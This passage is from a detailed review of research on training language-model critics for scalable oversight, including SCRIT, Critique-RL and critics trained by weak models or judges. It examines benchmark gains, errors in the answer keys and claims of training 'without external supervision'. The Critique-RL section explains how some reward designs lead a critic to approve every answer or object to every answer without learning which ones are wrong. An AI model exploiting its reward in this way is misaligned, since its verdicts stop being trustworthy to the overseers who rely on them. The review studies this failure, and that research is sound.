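The average ProcessBench score rose by 7.2 points, the 19% relative gain that Tang and colleagues report. All four parts of the benchmark rose by at least 7 points, so this gain doesn't depend on a single dataset, unlike the gains in correction accuracy. It is probably the best evidence that SCRIT improved the model's critiques. But training closed only about a third of the gap to o1-mini, half the share it closed on correction accuracy.

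Under the rule about right answers, F1 also rewards problem-solving. The rule has the largest effect on the hardest problems. The untrained model's score falls from 76.2 under the old rules to 68.9 under the new ones on GSM8K, and from 52.2 to 20.0 on Omni-MATH. Reporting scores under the old rules as well would have shown how much of the 7.2 points came from finding errors.

PRM800K is the exception, with a gain of only 0.9 points. This is surprising because its problems come from MATH, and F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench rose by 9.1. According to Zheng and colleagues, the flawed solutions in the part of PRM800K that SCRIT uses stop at the first error. A possible reason for the small gain is that these solutions never reach a final answer, so a critic can't compare the student's answer with its own and look for the reason they differ. If the trained critic often finds errors this way,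 cutting the solutions short would remove much of its advantage. Tang and colleagues don't discuss the result, and there may be a simpler explanation, such as subtler mistakes in the PRM800K solutions.

### More data and larger models

The first 10,000 of the 170,000 training examples produced about 70% of the total gain in correction accuracy, but only a third of the gain in F1.

The early jump in correction accuracy might come partly from learning the task's format. The critique format in RealCritic's prompt has the same parts, in the same order, as SCRIT's training examples. A model can probably learn this format from a few thousand examples, but would need more to learn to recognize many kinds of mistake. There is no sign that F1 had stopped improving with more data.

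Larger models were also better critics. After training on SCRIT data, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a correction accuracy of 41.7 and an F1 of 12.5. The 7-billion version reached 51.2 and 29.9, and the 72-billion version 58.3 and 45.1. These scores were all measured after training, so they don't show whether SCRIT helps large models more than small ones. SCRIT is meant to train a model without help from a stronger one. But in the preprint, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller models learned from data made by the 72-billion model, which resembles distillation from a stronger teacher.

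The COLM version adds a run with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does have a baseline. Correction accuracy rose from 53.9 to 56.5 and F1 from 35.8 to 41.5. The gain in correction accuracy was about half that of the 72-billion-parameter model, even though the smaller model started slightly ahead. With only two sizes, it's hard to say whether larger models benefit more.

### Repeated rounds

If a model can improve its own critiques, it should then be able to write better training data, which could improve it further. Tang and colleagues tested this over three rounds. After each round, the newly trained critic wrote and validated the next set of critiques, then trained on them. Correction accuracy and F1 both rose again in the second and third rounds.

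Tang and colleagues conclude that the critic was producing better and better training data. That is plausible, since a better validator should let through fewer bad corrections. But each round also gave the model more training, and F1 was still rising with more data at the end of the first round. Training another copy for just as long on fresh critiques from the original model would have shown whether the data had improved. Three rounds are also too few to tell where the gains would stop.

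Repeated critique seems to help only after training. When the RealCritic researchers asked the untrained Qwen model to reconsider its critique several times, its performance stayed about the same, and three of the other models got worse.

### From mathematics to science

SCRIT's main training data are mathematical, but three of the RealCritic datasets are largely about science. Tang and colleagues present the improvement on these as evidence that the skill transfers. On the balanced set, average correction accuracy across the three rose from 52.8% to 61.4%, but MMLU-STEM again accounts for most of the gain. ARC-Challenge rose by 4.9 points and GPQA fell by 1.6, so the evidence for transfer to science is weak.

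They also trained a separate critic on 10,000 critiques of scientific problems. Its results on the balanced set were better:

| Training data | Mathematics | Science | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 52.8 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics (170,000 examples) | 62.5 | 61.4 | 62.1 |
| Science (10,000 examples) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 63.9 |

The first two mathematics scores are averages of the individual dataset results. Tang and colleagues' own summary gives 60.2 and 64.5, but the second doesn't fit their overall average of 62.1. They also report a science gain of 10.6 points, but the gain calculated from their scores is 14.6.

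On these figures, training on 10,000 science examples raised the overall score more than training on 170,000 mathematics examples, and came within a point of matching it on mathematics. This could mean that critiquing is a fairly general skill, or that a small amount of training fixes habits that were lowering the model's scores everywhere. The three science datasets are multiple choice and the five mathematics datasets are open-ended, so changing the subject also changes the format. Results for the science-trained critic on ProcessBench would help explain the result, because that test requires the critic to locate the error.

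## What supervision SCRIT and later critics still use

SCRIT's training data depend on an answer key that other language models computed.

### Where the answer key came from

NuminaMath includes worked solutions, but Tang and colleagues could not assume they were correct. They therefore had Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a model specialized for mathematics, solve the problems again with software tools. A reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, scored the new solutions. If a solution scored above a threshold, its final answer went into the answer key.

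The resulting answer key contains many errors. The method was about 75% accurate on five benchmarks with known answers. People also checked its answers to 100 randomly chosen NuminaMath problems and found about 85% of them right, with a sampling error of about seven points either way. At 85%, roughly 68,000 of the 452,000 problems would have a wrong answer. The researchers also tried a majority vote among NuminaMath's solutions and those of two models, but it was less accurate than the method they used.

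When an entry in the key is wrong, correct and incorrect solutions swap roles. If the key gave $48 as the original price of the shirt in the earlier example, a solution ending in $48 would become the reference, and the student who correctly wrote $50 would count as wrong. Self-validation might catch some of these cases, since the validator doesn't use the key.

Tang and colleagues don't report the key's accuracy after filtering, so it's hard to say how many wrong entries reached the training data. SCRIT kept a problem only if at least one of the seven solution-writing models agreed with the key, which removed mistakes that only the specialist made. But it also dropped the problems on which all seven agreed with the key, and those entries were the most likely to be right.

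The critic improved despite errors in the key, which is mildly encouraging because human supervisors also make mistakes. No experiment varied the key's accuracy, so nobody knows how much error the method can tolerate.

The critic learned by comparing the solutions it critiqued with reference solutions, and the same seven models wrote both. None of them is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model that became the critic, and four are from other companies, DeepSeek and Mistral.

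### What "without external supervision" can mean

Tang and colleagues place SCRIT within scalable oversight because nobody gave the model correct critiques, and they treat the seven models' solutions only as inputs to the critic. They removed "genuine self-evolution" from the abstract of the COLM version but still use the phrase when they describe the repeated rounds, where they again add "without external supervision".

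That phrase could mean that SCRIT used no human-written critiques, which is true. It could also mean that SCRIT used no critic stronger than the model being trained, which is true of the 72-billion-parameter model, since it wrote and validated all its own training critiques, but not of the smaller models that learned from those critiques.

SCRIT relied on outside sources of correctness, so the phrase is false if it means that SCRIT had none. A specialist mathematics model with tools supplied the answers, a reward model selected them, and seven other models supplied the reasoning. The researchers also used human knowledge when they tested their threshold on benchmarks with known answers.

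How much this matters depends on what the supervisor lacks. A supervisor who has the right answers but no time to read hundreds of thousands of solutions could use SCRIT to produce the critiques. This is close to the 2016 definition of scalable oversight, which is about limited time. In Bowman's harder version, the supervisor may be unable to recognize a right answer, and then has no trustworthy reference solution to show the critic.

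### Critique-RL and the timid critic

Later experiments also avoid critiques from stronger models, but most still use information about which answers are right. The most detailed, *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), trains a critic by reinforcement learning and leaves the actor, the model that solves the problems, unchanged. The critic comments on each solution, and the actor then revises it.

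An obvious reward for the critic is whether the revised answer is right. Xie and colleagues had trained their code critic in a similar way. Xi and colleagues tried three versions on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- The critic earns 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- The critic earns the change in correctness, so +1 for a repaired answer and −1 for a spoiled one.
- The critic earns 1 for a repaired answer, 0.2 for a right answer that stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

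With either of the first two rewards, the critic made few right answers wrong but also corrected few wrong ones. With the third, it corrected more wrong answers but also put more right ones at risk.

To see why, suppose a critic can't tell 200 right answers from 100 wrong ones, and that if it objects to all 300, the actor repairs 40 wrong answers and spoils 50 right ones. Under the first reward, objecting gains 40 and loses 50, so the critic does better by approving everything. The second reward has the same effect because it only subtracts the original answer's score, which the critic can't change. The third reward subtracts only 0.2 for each spoiled answer, so objecting gains 40 and loses 10, and the critic does better by objecting to everything.

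Changing the reward for corrections moves the critic between these two habits without teaching it which answers are wrong. Xi and colleagues also found this in their training records, where each reward improved the critic's verdicts on either right answers or wrong answers and worsened them on the other group.

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 when its verdict on the original answer matches an automatic answer checker, and the revision doesn't count. In the second, training maximizes

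*r*_refine + *β*₁*r*_dis − *β*₂KL,

where *r*_refine rewards a right revised answer, *r*_dis is the verdict reward from the first stage, and KL is a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage critic. The weights *β*₁ and *β*₂ set the balance.

The table gives the actor's final accuracy, in per cent, with Qwen2.5-7B. The fine-tuned critic learned from example critiques without reinforcement learning. For the "correction only" column, Xi and colleagues ran Xie and colleagues' method themselves.

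| Test | No critic | Fine-tuned critic | Correction only | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 75.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| AQuA | 63.4 | 59.5 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| SVAMP | 80.3 | 83.0 | 85.1 | 89.7 |
| TheoremQA | 19.4 | 20.5 | 21.1 | 21.4 |

Critique-RL trained on problems from the first three datasets, where it gained an average of 9.02 points over using no critic. On the two datasets it hadn't trained on, it gained an average of 5.70 points, mostly from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. The gain was 2 points on TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, engineering, physics and finance. Compared with rewarding only the correction, Critique-RL gained an average of 3.9 points on the first three datasets and about 2.5 on the other two.

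A critic also requires extra computation, since the system has to answer, critique and revise. Xi and colleagues therefore trained an actor directly by reinforcement learning and took a vote over several of its answers. On MATH, voting over three answers gave 52.4% accuracy and voting over twelve gave 56.8%, compared with 58.4% with the critic. The self-correction method of Kumar and colleagues reached 56.5%.

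The critic is still weak at judging whether an answer is correct. When the researchers told the system which original answers were wrong, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 63.1% on MATH and from about 66% to 78% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

The problem is worse on hard questions, where a supervisor would most want help. In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) added tests on AIME, an American invitational mathematics exam. On the 2025 exam, the actor got 6.67% of the answers right. The fine-tuned critic's verdicts were also right 6.67% of the time, the same score it would have got by approving every answer. Critique-RL raised this to 30.1%, but the critic still failed to reject at least two-thirds of the wrong answers.

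The 2025 abstract describes the method as working "without stronger supervision". The ICLR version changes this to "without stronger labeling", which is more accurate. No stronger model writes the critiques, but an answer checker provides the reward at both stages. The trained critic doesn't need the checker.

One Critique-RL experiment comes close to SCRIT's setting. When a 7-billion-parameter critic reviewed the work of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.3% on a 500-problem sample of MATH and from 21.4% to 23.5% on TheoremQA. SCRIT's critic had shown no clear benefit over leaving that model's answers alone. The tests differ, though, and the gain on the MATH sample is only six problems.

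### Reasoning models and weaker critics

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, applied a similar idea to models that reason at length before answering. Each model answered mathematics problems and critiqued its own answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it only on the critiques that agreed with the known answer. They describe this as working "without reliance on external supervision", but the filter uses an answer key, so the dispute over SCRIT's wording applies here too.

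They mostly measured whether the models became better at solving problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 61.7%. Training on the same amount of the model's own correct solutions raised it only to 59.1%, so the critiques seem to have helped. On AIME 2024 the gain was 4.6 points, or between one and two of the exam's 30 problems. For the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, the average rose by half a point or less.

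In a second stage, a separate, strong model such as GPT-4o scored the quality of the reflection, which brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 65.1%.

Another way to avoid needing a stronger teacher is to use a weaker one. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had small models critique larger ones. Scalable oversight is about this situation, where a weaker party supervises a stronger one.

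In one test, a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model critiqued a 14-billion-parameter one on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Given 16 tries, the larger model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of the prompts without critiques and 90.8% with them. When Jin and colleagues instead reused, where possible, critiques that had turned a right answer wrong, the figure was still 88.0%. Much of the gain may have come from the chance to revise, but the test had no control in which the model revised without a critique. The content of the critiques mattered more on GPQA's science questions, where the score rose from 83.8% to 90.4% with ordinary critiques and fell to 83.3% with the bad ones.

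Jin and colleagues then trained the larger model to answer as it would have if it had seen a helpful critique. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best checkpoint but fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

They motivate the method with settings where reliable labels may be unavailable, but they kept a critique only if it met a rubric and the revised answer was correct. The experimenters therefore needed to know the right answer, even though the weak critic didn't.

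### Judges in place of answer keys

Essays and research reports have no final answer to check. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for such work, with a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, as the judge. The judge receives the task, first draft, critique and revision, and gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the writer followed the critique, and whether that aspect of the draft improved.

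The researchers then trained the writer, also an 8-billion-parameter model, to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. Its score on WritingBench rose from 72.33 to 75.96. When they alternated between training the critic and the writer for three rounds, the score reached 76.72.

Kim and colleagues, unlike Jin and colleagues, tested how much revision helps without the right critique. Before the writer had been trained, revising raised the score by 0.97 points with no critique, 0.55 with a critique of a different draft, and 2.78 with the right critique. Roughly a third of the immediate gain would therefore have come from a second pass alone.

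The judge might have been rewarding critiques that only it would rate highly. To test this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company, rescore 800 revisions. It picked the same best candidate as the judge for 89.5% of the prompts. In a small human evaluation, three university students also compared outputs on 50 prompts without knowing which system wrote which. The majority preferred the writer trained with the critic on 42 prompts and the original writer on 3.

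The judge was far larger than the critic, so this method relies on a bigger model. Even so, the trained critic helped the writer more than gpt-oss-120B did when it wrote the critiques itself. A model can apparently recognize a helpful critique after seeing the revision, even when it wouldn't have written one as good. This is another way for a critic to surpass its teacher, and it doesn't need an answer key, but someone has to establish that the judge's opinion is worth optimizing for.

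Xi and colleagues also tried Critique-RL on news summaries, with a reward model in place of the answer checker. The average score was 19.69 without a critic, 19.94 with an untrained critic and 20.81 with the trained one. They used the same reward model for training and for the final scores, so the result is weaker evidence than Kim and colleagues' human comparison.

### Does the skill carry over?

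A critic trained on mathematics would be much more useful if it could also find flaws in research plans or legal arguments, which have no answer key. To test whether it can, researchers would have to train a critic only on tasks with checkable answers and then have specialists assess its critiques of work that has no such answers.

None of these experiments does that. The table shows the test furthest from each critic's training.

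| Experiment | Source of the training signal | Furthest test | Checkable answers in that test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRIT | Answer key, reference solutions, self-validation | Science questions | Yes |
| Critique-RL, mathematics | Answer checker | TheoremQA | Yes |
| Critique-RL, summaries | Reward model | More news summaries | No |
| Self-critique fine-tuning | Answer key, then a strong judge | Science questions | Yes |
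| Weak critics | Correct revisions and a rubric | New questions of the same kind | Yes |
| Writing and research critic | gpt-oss-120B as judge | Other writing and research tasks | No |

The two critics in the table that were tested without checkable answers were also trained without them. Xi and colleagues cite the improved summaries as evidence that their approach generalizes to open-ended tasks. The training method does generalize to these tasks, but the critic that improved the summaries had been trained on summaries.

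There is some evidence that critics can make a shorter step, learning something about where reasoning fails from signals about final answers. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues trained critics without any labels on individual steps, and two of them averaged 68 and 77 at finding the first error on ProcessBench. SCRIT also improved on ProcessBench, but its evaluation changed the scoring rules, so the results can't be compared directly. ProcessBench also covers only mathematics, and the AIME results show how unreliable a critic's verdicts can become even there when the problems get harder.

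### Replication and newer models

A search found no independent replications of SCRIT or direct comparisons with it. Xi and colleagues cite SCRIT but compare Critique-RL with other methods, including Critic-CoT and SuperCorrect. Replicating SCRIT would take some work, because Tang and colleagues give their prompts and training settings but don't link to code, model weights or the 170,000 critiques. The papers on Critique-RL, self-critique fine-tuning, weak critics and the writing critic all link to code.

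Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and o1-mini date from 2024, and newer models have overtaken them, so coming close to o1-mini no longer means coming close to the best critics. A newer model might also gain less from SCRIT, since it may approve fewer wrong steps before training. But newer models could also produce a more accurate answer key and solve some of the problems that SCRIT dropped. Rerunning the comparison between the contrastive and direct critics on a current model would show whether reference solutions still help.
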